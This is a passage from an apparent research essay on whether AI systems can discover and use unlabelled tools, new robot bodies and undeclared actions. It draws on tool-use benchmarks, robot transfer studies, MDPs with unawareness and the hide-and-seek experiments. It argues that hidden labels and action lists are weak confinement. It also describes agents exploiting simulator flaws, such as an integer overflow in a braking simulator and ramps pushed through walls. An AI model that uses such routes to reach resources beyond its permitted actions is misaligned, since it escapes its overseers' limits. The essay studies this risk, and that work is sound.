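| Disguised, with time limits | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Disguised, with all three difficulties | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Most of the models relied heavily on tool names, but three did well without them, though they took more actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 25 actions for the five tasks when the tools had their real names and 81 when the names were disguised. Nearly all the extra actions came early. In one set of episodes, it averaged about 42 actions on the first task and fewer than 6 on the fifth, when the minimum was 5. By then it had learned almost everything it needed about the tools, with no change to its weights.

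A model can score low because it stops early, even if it might have learned the tools. GPT-5.4 completed 10% of the episodes with disguised names, and every time it failed with disguised tools, it had ended the episode early. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of episodes when set to reason briefly and all of them when set to reason at length. All its failures at the lower setting were also early exits.

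The added difficulties imitate unreliable software. Seven of the 28 codes switched to different tools between tasks, valid calls failed at random 15% of the time, and some tasks had to be finished within 10 actions of a triggering command. With all three difficulties, the mean completion rate was 0.03, though this understates what the best models could do. Gemini 3.5 Flash still solved an average of four tasks out of five, and Claude Sonnet 5, which completed no episodes, solved nearly three.

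The reassigned codes show how well the models used what they had learned. Suppose the code that used to read files now lists scheduled jobs. The model's record shows which code used to list scheduled jobs. That code must now run something else, possibly the file reader, so it is the best one to try next. In this benchmark, repeating this step finds any missing tool within six extra calls, while trying the other codes at random takes about 14 on average.

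The models rarely did this. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried the next code in the chain within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for random choice. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 14% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, only slightly above chance. After a reassignment, both typically took more than five times as many extra actions as the chain would have required. They recovered by searching through the tools, which works as long as actions require few resources.

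Toh and colleagues also gave four of the models a persistent memory. Each model recorded what each code did and how it had solved earlier tasks, and the harness added these notes to its input at every step. The mean completion rate rose by 0.08 with disguised names alone, by 0.14 with reassigned codes and by 0.09 with all the difficulties combined. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate rose from 0.20 to 0.50 in the combined setting. But notes can go out of date when codes are reassigned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used obsolete codes slightly more often with memory than without it, although it completed more episodes overall.

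### OpaqueToolsBench

The tools in ScrambleToolBench would be easy to explain if their real names weren't hidden. Hallinan and colleagues use the term documentation opacity for cases like this, where a tool behaves predictably but its description is missing or wrong. Other tools have intrinsic opacity because their behaviour is too complicated to describe fully. For example, even the engineers who built a search engine can't predict how it will rank the results of every query.

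OpaqueToolsBench has three environments. The first tests documentation opacity by removing the names and some or all of the documentation from simple functions, such as one that finds the area of a polygon. The other two test intrinsic opacity. In one, the model plays chess by choosing which engine picks each move, without knowing how the engines differ. In the other, it answers obscure questions using nine search tools that cover different parts of a document collection, and sometimes a tenth that covers all of it.

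Hallinan and colleagues propose ToolObserver, a method in which an agent attempts a task, a second model reads the record and rewrites the tool descriptions, and the agent tries again with the new descriptions. For the simple functions, the second model receives only what the tools returned. For chess and search, it works from training examples and also receives the correct answers or an evaluation of the chess positions.

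The method worked very well for the simple functions. When GPT-5 had real descriptions but no information about parameters, its accuracy was zero at first because it kept calling the functions without any values. After the rewriting, its accuracy was 0.86, compared with 0.95 with complete documentation. Even when it started with only meaningless names, it reached 0.80.

The gains were smaller for tools that are hard to describe. In one chess test, each engine played well in only one phase of the game and moved randomly in the others. GPT-5 chose the right engine for 23.5% of moves with the original descriptions, 40.1% with rewritten ones, and 64.4% with accurate ones. With nine search tools, rewriting the descriptions raised its accuracy on the questions from 18.1% to 21.9%, close to the 22.5% it achieved with accurate descriptions. Adding the tenth tool reduced the gain to 0.3 percentage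 points.

The rewritten chess descriptions show how the method can go wrong. One engine plays well only in openings and moves at random in endgames, but the method described it as best in simplified positions, "especially endgames". In a second test, the engines differed only in strength. The method credited the strongest engine with solid defence and the weakest with an eye for immediate tactics, but neither description indicated which was stronger. GPT-5 chose the strongest engine 29.1% of the time with the new descriptions, up from 24.9%, and every time when the descriptions included the engines' ratings. The new descriptions sound like ordinary chess commentary, so the model may have drawn on its earlier knowledge of chess to give a plausible explanation that the evidence didn't support.

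Another approach keeps the raw results and skips the rewriting. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) let a model try its tools before any task in an isolated copy of the environment, so mistakes did not affect the real system. At each step of a task, the model then saw up to three short excerpts from the saved responses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate on multi-step tasks rose from 41.75% to 49.75%. The excerpts helped because documentation often explains how to call a tool without showing what it returns.

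### Familiar tools under unfamiliar names

A sceptic could object that neither benchmark's tools are really unfamiliar. A model that gets back a list of running programs can recognise it, whatever the tool is called. The goals in ScrambleToolBench are in plain English, and the error messages reveal the parameters. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to assign 28 codes to 28 tools, but identifying the right one takes only 98 bits. The model learned nearly everything else in pretraining, including what files, ports and scheduled jobs are for.

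The objection is right that these scores measure a model's ability to match unknown controls to effects it already understands. The scores show that a model can do this within one episode, so hidden labels are a weak safeguard. A language model running the greenhouse would already understand cooling and would need to learn only which control provides it.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of learning unfamiliar effects. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so a player must work out what each action does and what counts as winning. According to Chollet (2026), its designers avoided language and outside knowledge, and people can solve all the games. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026), the organization behind it, reported that the leading AI systems scored 0.26%.

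Knowledge of other games caused some of the failures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris and Breakout, then wasted actions testing the wrong ideas. One model treated a game about combining keys as a version of Breakout.

Newer models have largely overcome this. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reported a best score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its reasoning between requests. With its reasoning preserved and at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it wasn't succeeding by exhaustive search. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup that also preserved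 its reasoning.

The model was the same in both setups, so the gap between them shows how much performance depends on keeping what the model learns during an episode. The model already had general skills, such as testing a hypothesis and planning ahead, but it had to discover what its actions did in each game. ARC Prize notes that the games follow fixed rules and have definite endings. A misting valve whose effect weakens as the tank empties would be harder to learn about.

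### Whether an agent tries an unexplained tool

An agent can learn from a tool's results only if it calls the tool. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues gave language models long-division problems and between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless names, one of which would return the answer. The largest Qwen3.5 model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, solved 157 of 180 problems by hand and called no tools in 154. It found the useful tool 2% of the time, which rose to 60% when the instructions mentioned that one of the tools could solve the problem. A much smaller model from the same family tried about three tools per problem from the start, because it was bad at division. These models ran with extended reasoning turned off, and none in this experiment was close to the frontier.

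Some developers train models to be more willing to experiment. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) presents ToolMaster, a method that trains a model to test unfamiliar tools before relying on them. A practical reason for this comes from *Toolcompass*, which reports that a training method that greatly reduced tool calls led to lower success with unseen applications than one that allowed more.

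ToolMaster warns that this tendency to experiment may be unsafe when a tool has side effects, such as changing data. ScrambleToolBench avoids the problem because its disguised tools only look up or convert information, so a wrong guess wastes only an action. But each trial of an unlabelled misting valve would use water from the shared tank. A language model might leave the valve alone while the vent keeps the house in range, then start experimenting on the first afternoon when the vent isn't enough.

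## How robot models trained on web data control a new body

A language model can operate a misting valve by writing a tool's name, because the harness accepts text. A robot arm needs precise motor commands many times a second, and the web contains very few examples of them. A model trained on the web may have learned what a cup looks like and that it spills when tipped. This knowledge helps move an unfamiliar arm only if something connects the knowledge to the arm's commands.

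### From web images to motor commands

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text, largely from the web, so it can describe a photograph or answer questions about it. Developers turn it into a vision-language-action model by training it further on recordings of robots, often made while a person steers the robot remotely. This model takes in camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current position, and outputs a short series of motions. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the idea to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023.

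These models can't learn every robot body from examples. Even Open X-Embodiment, which pools recordings from different robots, covers only a few dozen types (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, *LAP*, 2026).

A command for one body often has a different effect on another. Turning the shoulder by 10 degrees moves the gripper about 10 cm on an arm that reaches 60 cm from the shoulder, but only about 7 cm on an arm that reaches 40 cm. That difference could make the second arm miss a cup that the first would grasp. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a 2026 survey, adds that the same action may need different joints and timing on different bodies.

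The extra training can also overwrite the web knowledge it is meant to use. In *Beyond Data Scaling*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that this can happen when the whole model is trained on robot recordings, because the recordings show a narrow range of scenes. When they froze the image-processing part and the lower half of the language layers during this stage, later success on a simulated benchmark rose by 3.7 percentage points.

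### Motions written as phrases

Many vision-language-action models represent motions with codes that have no connection to words. Zha and colleagues suspected this was why the models failed on new robots. In February 2026 they introduced LAP-3B, which learns to describe motions in ordinary language, such as "move forward 5 cm".

Software produces these phrases from existing recordings, so nobody has to write them. It adds up how far the gripper moved over a short series of steps, rounds the result and fills in a template with a verb, direction, distance and unit. If the gripper moved 5.2 cm forward and 0.3 cm to the left, the phrase is "move forward 5 cm". Other templates cover tilting, rotating, and opening or closing the gripper.

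LAP-3B doesn't generate phrases while it controls a robot, because that would be too slow. The phrases affect only what the main model learns. A smaller network takes the main model's internal activity as input and outputs changes in the gripper's position and angle, fast enough to control the arm 25 times a second. Separate control software converts these changes into joint movements, so LAP-3B doesn't have to calculate how a new arm's joints produce a movement.

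Zha and colleagues tested LAP-3B on three robots that were not in its training data. One was a familiar make of arm with a new gripper and camera position. The others were a six-joint YAM arm and a seven-joint Kinova arm. Each robot attempted two tasks, such as putting an object in a container or pulling a tissue from a box, with 20 trials per task. LAP-3B succeeded in over 50% of trials on average, about twice the rate of the best comparison model.

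Five publicly released models scored zero on all three robots. One was a version of π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, tuned for the robot that supplied most of LAP-3B's training data. It did about as well as LAP-3B on that robot, so a general lack of skill does not explain its failure on the other three.

The released models differ from LAP-3B in many ways, so their failure doesn't show that the phrases made the difference. Better evidence comes from comparison models that Zha and colleagues trained with the same architecture and the same robot data. They changed only how the training represented actions to the main model:

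- One model learned to predict compressed codes for motions.
- One wrote motions as strings of digits.
- One had no motion prediction in its main part, leaving this entirely to the smaller network.

The model that wrote digits barely moved, even on the familiar robot. LAP-3B beat the other two by about 15 percentage points there, and the best comparison model by roughly 30 points on the unfamiliar robots. All these models learned from movements of the gripper rather than the joints, so a shared coordinate system was evidently not enough, and the wording of the training targets also mattered.

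The comparison models' mistakes suggest they had trouble turning a sensible goal into accurate movement. One often reached too far and grasped the tissue box instead of the tissue. When the task was to sort objects into a basket, both models that could move went straight to the basket without picking anything up.

### Hiding the gripper from the camera

*Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) offers a different explanation for failures on new bodies. Many robots have a camera on the wrist, and the gripper fills much of its view. A model trained with one gripper comes to depend on that gripper's appearance, so a new one makes every image from this camera look different from the training images. Piseno, Tevet and Liu note that the grippers in LAP-3B's tests all had two parallel jaws of the same colour, which left this problem largely untested.

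A method published in June 2026 hides the gripper from the model. Software uses the robot's geometry and current joint positions to calculate which parts of the wrist-camera image the gripper covers, and the model ignores those parts. During training, the shape of the hidden area is varied randomly to keep the model from relying on the outline of one gripper. The researchers applied this method to π0.5, using recordings of a single type of arm and gripper.

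The model still outputs joint commands for its original robot, so software has to convert them for the new one. For each command, the software calculates where the original gripper's two tips would go, then finds joint positions that put the new robot's tips in the same places. On a five-fingered hand, it uses the tips of the thumb and middle finger.

Piseno and colleagues tested this model, LAP-3B and the tuned version of π0.5 on four robots, with 48 trials for each combination. The tuned π0.5 used the same translator on the three new robots. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model completed the task.

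| Robot | Tuned π0.5 | LAP-3B | Model with hidden gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original arm and gripper | 77.1 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Same arm, new gripper | 37.5 | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| YAM arm and gripper | 43.8 | 29.2 | 70.8 |
| Same arm, five-fingered hand | 16.7 | 31.2 | 62.5 |

Hiding the gripper raised the tuned π0.5's average success on the new robots from 33% to 67%. A version of π0.5 trained with no wrist camera at all completed much less of each task, even on the original robot, so the model needed the camera's view of everything except the gripper.

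These results also complicate the case for phrases. The tuned π0.5 had scored zero on new robots in the earlier tests, including a YAM arm, but with a translator it did about as well as LAP-3B. The tasks differed, so the translator may not account for the whole change. LAP-3B averaged 31%, well below the earlier figure of over 50%. LAP-3B may have been at a disadvantage because its public code didn't cover the new robots and Piseno and colleagues had to write some of the control software.

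The researchers conclude that transfer depends on hiding the gripper rather than on aligning the robots' actions. Their experiment supports the claim about the gripper better than the claim about actions. Every model they tested on a new robot had software that converted its output into suitable joint commands, so the experiment could not show what happens without it. The action representation can still limit transfer until that conversion is solved, after which the robot's appearance becomes the next limit.

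### Where the missing knowledge comes from

The model with the hidden gripper completed 62.5% of its trials with a five-fingered hand, though it had never controlled one before. A file describing the hand's geometry supplied the information about its joints that the model lacked. Engineers normally have such a file, so a model's ignorance of a new body's mechanics offers little protection once they want it to control that body.

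Other researchers have divided the task in the same way. In *KITE* (2026), one network predicts what contact the robot should make with an object, and another converts this into commands for a particular body. The second network learns to control a new body from a model of its joints and links, without demonstrations. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes a model that outputs gripper positions. After training on a six-joint arm, it succeeded in 63.9% of trials on that arm and 62.2% on a seven-joint arm from another manufacturer. The researchers left out the external camera in this test, so the model probably had less evidence that the arm had changed.

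A model may not need training on robot data to control a robot. *MotorMind* (2026) connects a general vision-language model to a robot through a fixed set of basic actions. This resembles giving a language model a tool with a written description, because web data already includes what the actions mean and other software carries them out.

All these systems apply broad knowledge to a new actuator through a shared representation. A phrase such as "move forward 5 cm" links what the model learned about cups to a gripper's motion, and a position in space links one gripper's motion to another's. Without such a link, a model could recognise the cup and still send the arm to the wrong place.

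### Bodies that still need data

Some recent systems still need recordings from each new robot. Yang and colleagues, who published VLAct in August 2026, trained it on data from single-arm and two-armed robots before adapting it to a simulated humanoid. Its success rate was 49.5% with a fifth of the available humanoid recordings and 54.0% with all of them. The same kind of model without the earlier robot training reached 48.8% with all of the recordings, so the earlier training replaced most, but not all, of the humanoid data.

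VLAct needs some data because its developers discard its old output layers and attach a new one for each application. Like the greenhouse controller's untrained output for the valve, the new layer starts with no learned link between its commands and their effects. During the earlier training, the robots share an output for opening and closing the gripper, because that action is much the same on any robot. Arms with different joints get separate outputs, because a shared number could stand for an elbow on one robot and a wrist on another.

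The leading companies still rely on examples from new bodies. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even when the robot has a very different shape and different sensors. But the same announcement calls moving skills between bodies "incredibly difficult". In November 2026 the company introduced a more dexterous and reliable model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

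Physical Intelligence asks customers to upload recordings and adapt its models to their own robots, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Its π0.7 model has folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning this skill only on much smaller robots. But MoveTheNeedle.news reports in *Physical Intelligence* (2026) that the model had already trained on the industrial arms for other tasks. The model therefore applied a new skill to a familiar actuator, which is easier than using one it had never controlled.

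The startup Dream Labs went further in October 2026 with Dream-1. In *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), the company says the model can control two-armed robots it has never encountered, without demonstrations or further training. The robots must have parallel grippers, so they still share an important part of their design with familiar ones.

### Familiar motions and unfamiliar effects

LAP-3B and the model with the hidden gripper succeeded at simple tasks with one arm. Zha and colleagues had to train LAP-3B further on each robot before it could hang a roll of tape on a rack or fold a towel. They have not tested it on tasks that require very fast reactions or extreme precision. The five-fingered hand in the other experiment worked only as a pair of pincers, because the translator used two fingertips. It could not, for instance, roll an object between its fingers, because the original gripper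 had no equivalent movement.

All these robots also move objects by moving a gripper or a hand, so a shared representation is fairly easy to find. An electrically controlled misting valve has nothing equivalent to "forward" or "5 cm". LAP-3B's phrases and motion commands don't include a valve setting, so it could not open the valve halfway, even if the main model had learned from the web exactly how mist cools a greenhouse.

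If a valve had a handle and the owner put a robot arm beside it, the model could open the valve just by grasping and turning the handle, which its commands already cover. It could then reach the neighbours' water without anyone adding the valve to its action set.

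## When trial and error finds an unknown action

A robot arm that can already grasp and turn things can open a valve by its handle without a new action, but the greenhouse controller needs one if an electrician has connected the valve and nobody has added "open the valve" to the controller's list of actions. It could find the command by trying things that aren't on the list, if its engineers had built it to do so. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) worked out when such a search succeeds and how long it takes in *MDPs with Unawareness*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard framework of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.

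### The explore action

In this model, the agent can at first perform only some of its actions. It also has an "explore" action, which is available in every state and never changes the state. Exploring sometimes adds a new action to those the agent can perform. The agent must then use the new action to learn what it does.

The discovery probability, D(j,t), is the chance that the t-th try finds a new action when j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier tries have failed. Halpern and colleagues assume that having more actions left to find never makes finding one harder. How D changes with t depends on the search. D rises when someone feels for the power button on a new phone, because each try rules out part of the surface. It falls when someone looks for a proof and may come to doubt that one exists. If each try is a random test, D stays constant.

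Trial and error may have to search through far more possibilities than there are useful actions. In a video game, for example, the possible inputs include every combination of key presses, mouse movements and eye movements in front of a webcam, but only a few of them affect the game.

### Whether the search succeeds

Suppose that only one action remains to be found. The chance that the first t tries all miss it is

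(1 − D(1,1)) × (1 − D(1,2)) × … × (1 − D(1,t)).

The sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + … determines whether this product shrinks to zero. Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to come near the best possible reward if the sum is finite, no single try is certain to succeed, and that reward requires an undiscovered action. This holds even if the agent knows how many actions exist and how much the best one is worth. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best possible reward with any probability below 1.

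In the paper's example of a search that can fail forever, try number t succeeds with probability D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)². The first three tries therefore succeed with probabilities 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, and the chance that all three miss is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 = 5/8. The chance that the first t tries all miss is (t+2)/(2(t+1)), which is always more than one half. So the agent's chance of finding the action never exceeds one half, however long it searches.

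If D stays at 1%, the chance that all t tries miss is 0.99^t. This falls below one half after 69 tries and below 1% after 459. The table compares these two searches with one in which D falls more slowly.

| D(1,t) | Sum over all tries | Found within 10 tries | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t+1)² | Finite | 45.5% | 49.5% | 49.95% |
| 1/(t+1) | Infinite | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
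| 1% | Infinite | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |

The constant 1% search is the worst of the three after ten tries and the best after a thousand. In general, how fast the sum grows determines how fast an agent can learn. If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries, learning takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and the precision required. If it grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm, learning takes exponential time. Halpern and colleagues suggest that in such cases robot designers should program the actions by hand.

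### Finding the valve

Suppose the greenhouse controller sends one random command to the building's equipment every ten minutes, and 1% of the possible commands open the valve. The controller has an even chance of finding the valve within about 11.5 hours and a 99% chance within a little over three days. If there are only 100 possible commands and it never repeats one, it will find the valve within 17 hours.

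A more obscure command would delay this search but not keep it from eventually succeeding, because each random try would still have the same nonzero chance of success, and those chances add up to infinity over unlimited tries. If only one particular sequence of four bytes opens the valve, a 99% chance of finding it takes about 20 billion tries. That would take roughly 376,000 years at one try every ten minutes, or five and a half hours for a program that could test a million sequences a second.

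A limit on the number of tries makes the sum finite. If the control panel locks permanently after ten wrong commands, a controller with a 1% chance per try has a 9.6% chance of finding the valve. But this assumes the controller guesses at random. A controller that had learned from text how engineers name commands might try "open_valve" first, so its D would be much higher at the start.

URMAX, the algorithm that Halpern and colleagues propose, explores in each state until the sum of D(1,t) reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For a greenhouse with 20 possible readings, a δ of 0.01 and a constant D(1,t) of 1%, this means exploring 899 times at each reading. URMAX then sets the reward for exploring in that state to minus infinity, so it stops exploring there.

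URMAX must be given D in advance. If the designers put it at 1% when it is really 0.1%, there is a 41% chance that all 899 tries at a given reading will miss the valve. If the agent doesn't know how many states and actions there are, a longer version of the algorithm keeps restarting with larger guesses forever.

### An agent that takes its list to be complete

These results apply to an agent that knows there may be actions it hasn't discovered. Halpern and colleagues set aside the agent that is unaware of this possibility, because the mathematics is trivial when undiscovered actions play no part in its decisions. That case matters a great deal for new actuators. An ordinary greenhouse controller has four combinations of heater and vent and no explore action. Even if it keeps learning, it experiments only with those four combinations, so it could run for years without opening the valve. If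 it assigns no probability to other actions existing, it expects exploring only to waste time.

Unknown states are easier to discover than unknown actions, because a familiar action can lead to an unfamiliar state. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has a fixed set of actions but reaches states it didn't know existed. The agent first assigns a new state the average value of the states it already knows, then learns from experience.

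An agent can also discover an action by asking for help, as in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), where the agent can't perform an action it is unaware of. In the greenhouse, one answer from the owner could replace three days of random commands, but the controller would still need some sign that there was something to ask about.

### A robot that searched for ways to walk

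*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2016) applied the theory to a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joints. The robot had to travel five metres from the centre of an arena to its edge. Each action was a sequence of four postures. At the finest setting tested without human help, six leg joints could each take three positions, which gives 3⁶ = 729 postures and 729⁴, or about 282 billion, possible actions. The robot had to find the actions that moved it without making it fall.

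In 24 hours of random testing, the robot found 89 useful actions at this setting. It found 131 at a coarser setting with about 17 million possible actions. In a third run, a human expert supplied hints, such as that certain joints should move in a certain direction and that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. The robot then found 180 useful actions among about 6.6 trillion possible ones. Bad hints made it do worse than random testing. Rong and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact differences between these figures don't mean much.

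The robot combined useful actions and found more than 15 ways to reach the edge without falling. The best was to walk backwards at 0.084 metres per second, about a quarter of the best known speed for this model of robot. A simpler program that tried random sequences of actions for the same length of time never moved the robot more than 0.34 metres before it fell.

The robot controlled all its joints from the start and lacked only useful ways to combine them, so the experiment doesn't test whether a system can find a newly installed actuator. It does suggest that a system can gain abilities its designers never programmed, even if no one adds an actuator, which makes action confinement harder to judge from a list of parts.

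### Beliefs after a discovery

An agent that discovers a new action or outcome has to fit it into its existing beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't do this, because it only removes possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescales the rest. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for the opposite case, in which the set of possibilities grows. The rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes it as

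π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F),

where E and F are any two events the agent already knew about, and π₀ and π₁ are its probabilities before and after the discovery.

Suppose the controller assigns a probability of 0.6 to the vent keeping the house in range on a hot afternoon and 0.4 to the vent leaving it too hot. It then learns that the vent can also jam, and assigns that outcome a probability of 0.1. The old probabilities shrink to 0.54 and 0.36, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

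A new action instead splits existing possibilities, because in this theory each possibility specifies what every known action would do. Once the valve is known, "the vent works" splits into two possibilities, one in which mist would also work and one in which it wouldn't. Their probabilities must still add up to 0.6, but the rule doesn't determine how to divide that total. The controller could follow the rule while believing that mist always works or that it never does.

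Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probabilities of new events, but point out that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's starting beliefs either. So in the greenhouse, the rule preserves what the controller already believed about the vent, but any belief about the valve's effect has to come from trials, instructions or broader knowledge.

Preserving the old ratios isn't always sensible. If the owner installed the valve because the vent kept failing, discovering the valve should lower the controller's confidence in the vent. *Unforeseen Evidence* handles such cases by combining the rule with ordinary updating on whatever evidence the discovery brings. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) models growing awareness without requiring the ratios to stay the same.

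Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, asks why an agent should trust the ratios between its old probabilities once it learns that its list of possibilities was incomplete. Even a little doubt about them can change which probabilities the agent acts on. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in one set of probabilities and 10% confident in another, and always acts on the set it considers most likely. If a discovery can extend the first set in ten equally plausible ways but the second in only one, each extension of the first gets 9% confidence, and the agent switches to the second set, at 10%. An observer would think the agent had broken the rule of preserving its old ratios, although it had applied that rule to every set.

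The original theory also allows agents to believe at every stage that they know all the possibilities, however often they have been wrong. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) add an outcome called "none of the above", whose value can reflect fear or excitement about the unknown. But they leave anticipating new actions to future work, so even this version gives the controller no reason to look for a valve.

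### When trying a command carries it out

Discovery is safe in this model because the explore action changes nothing in the world. This is realistic for some kinds of search. Halpern and colleagues explain that exploring in chess corresponds to thinking, which takes only time, and reading a manual is similar. But a controller that looks for a valve by sending random commands discovers it by opening it, so the search itself can be dangerous.

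Hou and colleagues trained a policy that searches by trial and error, writing its own commands byte by byte. Its environments carried out valid commands immediately and rejected invalid ones without changing state, and the learning algorithm applied a small penalty for the invalid ones. In a grid-crossing task, the environment accepted only about 1% of the commands, and one training run executed 4,545 out of 561,366. If a greenhouse worked like this, hundreds of failed tries might do no harm, but the successful one would release water. The same random search could also trigger any other command the equipment accepts, including one that does lasting damage.

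Rong and colleagues avoided this problem by testing actions in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. Their definition of a useful action also excludes any that would destroy the robot or leave it out of control. A simulated greenhouse with a misting valve would likewise let the controller find the valve without using water. But the simulator's builder would already have supplied the knowledge of mist that the controller's narrow world model lacked.

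In the model, finding an action and learning what it does are also separate steps. URMAX first assumes that a newly found action earns the highest possible reward, so the agent tries it. It counts the action as known in a given state only after more than (4NTR/ε)³ uses, where N is the number of states, R is the maximum reward, ε sets the precision and T is the time a good policy needs to reach its usual average reward. With 20 readings as the states, R = 1, ε = 0.1 and T = 1, the agent would have to open the valve more than 512 million times at each reading before the action counted as known. This threshold comes from a worst-case guarantee. With the simple temperature equation, sixteen openings were enough for a good estimate of the cooling.

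A controller that finds commands by sending them has already opened the valve by the time the valve appears on its list of actions, so the owner can't inspect the list and remove the valve first. The owner could do that if finding the valve and using it were separate steps.

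## What exploring agents have discovered in experiments

An agent can have every command it needs without having learned what those commands can achieve. This was initially true of the simulated agents that researchers at OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek in 2019. Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents learned to use boxes and ramps as tools, although they got no reward for touching either.

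### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game of hide-and-seek between one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The arena has 3 to 9 movable boxes, two ramps, and walls that change position between games. Each game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward. At every later step, the hiders get 1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. The only other part of the score is a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the arena.

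Agents can move, grab a nearby object, and lock an object so that only their own team can unlock it. With these commands they developed six strategies in turn:

1. At first, the hiders simply ran away and the seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After about 75 million more, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in.
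4. Another 10 million games later, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned "box surfing". They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
6. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building.

Surfing works because the move command pushes an agent whether or not it is on the ground. If the agent is standing on a box and holding it, the box moves too. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that there were some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

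The seekers had the commands for surfing from the first game, and the boxes and ramps were already there. They just didn't know that combining these would get them into a shelter. Someone who tested them after 300 million games would probably have seen no surfing, and might have concluded that locking up the ramps was enough to keep the hiders safe. The hiders were safe because the seekers' knowledge was narrow, and further training ended that safety without adding any actuator.

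In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from the seekers. They used the preparation period to push the motionless seekers into a corner and trap them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

### Conditions for discovery

Tools were hard to discover because only very specific sequences of actions increased the reward. For example, putting a single box in the wrong place did not hide anyone. Competition helped because each team's successful strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve.

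Baker and colleagues compared this with rewarding agents for reaching situations they had rarely visited. Those agents moved boxes a great deal when the reward depended only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it depended on everything the agents could observe. A designer therefore had to indicate that boxes mattered for this method to make agents experiment much with them.

Varied surroundings also helped. All six strategies appeared when the walls changed from game to game, even with only one agent on each team. Without walls, larger teams reached four strategies and one-agent teams reached two.

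The training also needed scale and extra information. The standard version reached the fourth strategy after 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, which took 34 hours on a large computing system. Versions that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached it. During training, a separate network estimated how well each game was going, using the positions of objects that the agents couldn't see. When the researchers hid those objects from this network too, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got past using ramps.

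The number of games in this experiment is a poor guide to how long a real greenhouse controller would take to learn what a valve does. A controller that acts every ten minutes would need about 600,000 years to take 31.7 billion steps, but a valve that cools the greenhouse within minutes is far easier to learn about than a shelter made of several boxes.

### Flaws in simulators

Some of the agents' discoveries depended on mistakes in the simulated physics. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way* that hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

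Evolutionary algorithms had been finding such flaws for decades. These algorithms score a population of candidate designs, copy the better ones with random changes, and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of unexpected results from researchers who use these methods.

In 1997, a researcher wanted software that would gently brake an aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They worked by creating a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot, although the same commands could have been disastrous on a real ship.

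Another simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures made of fewer cells. The algorithm produced tiny creatures whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed these cells back out, which moved the creatures across the floor.

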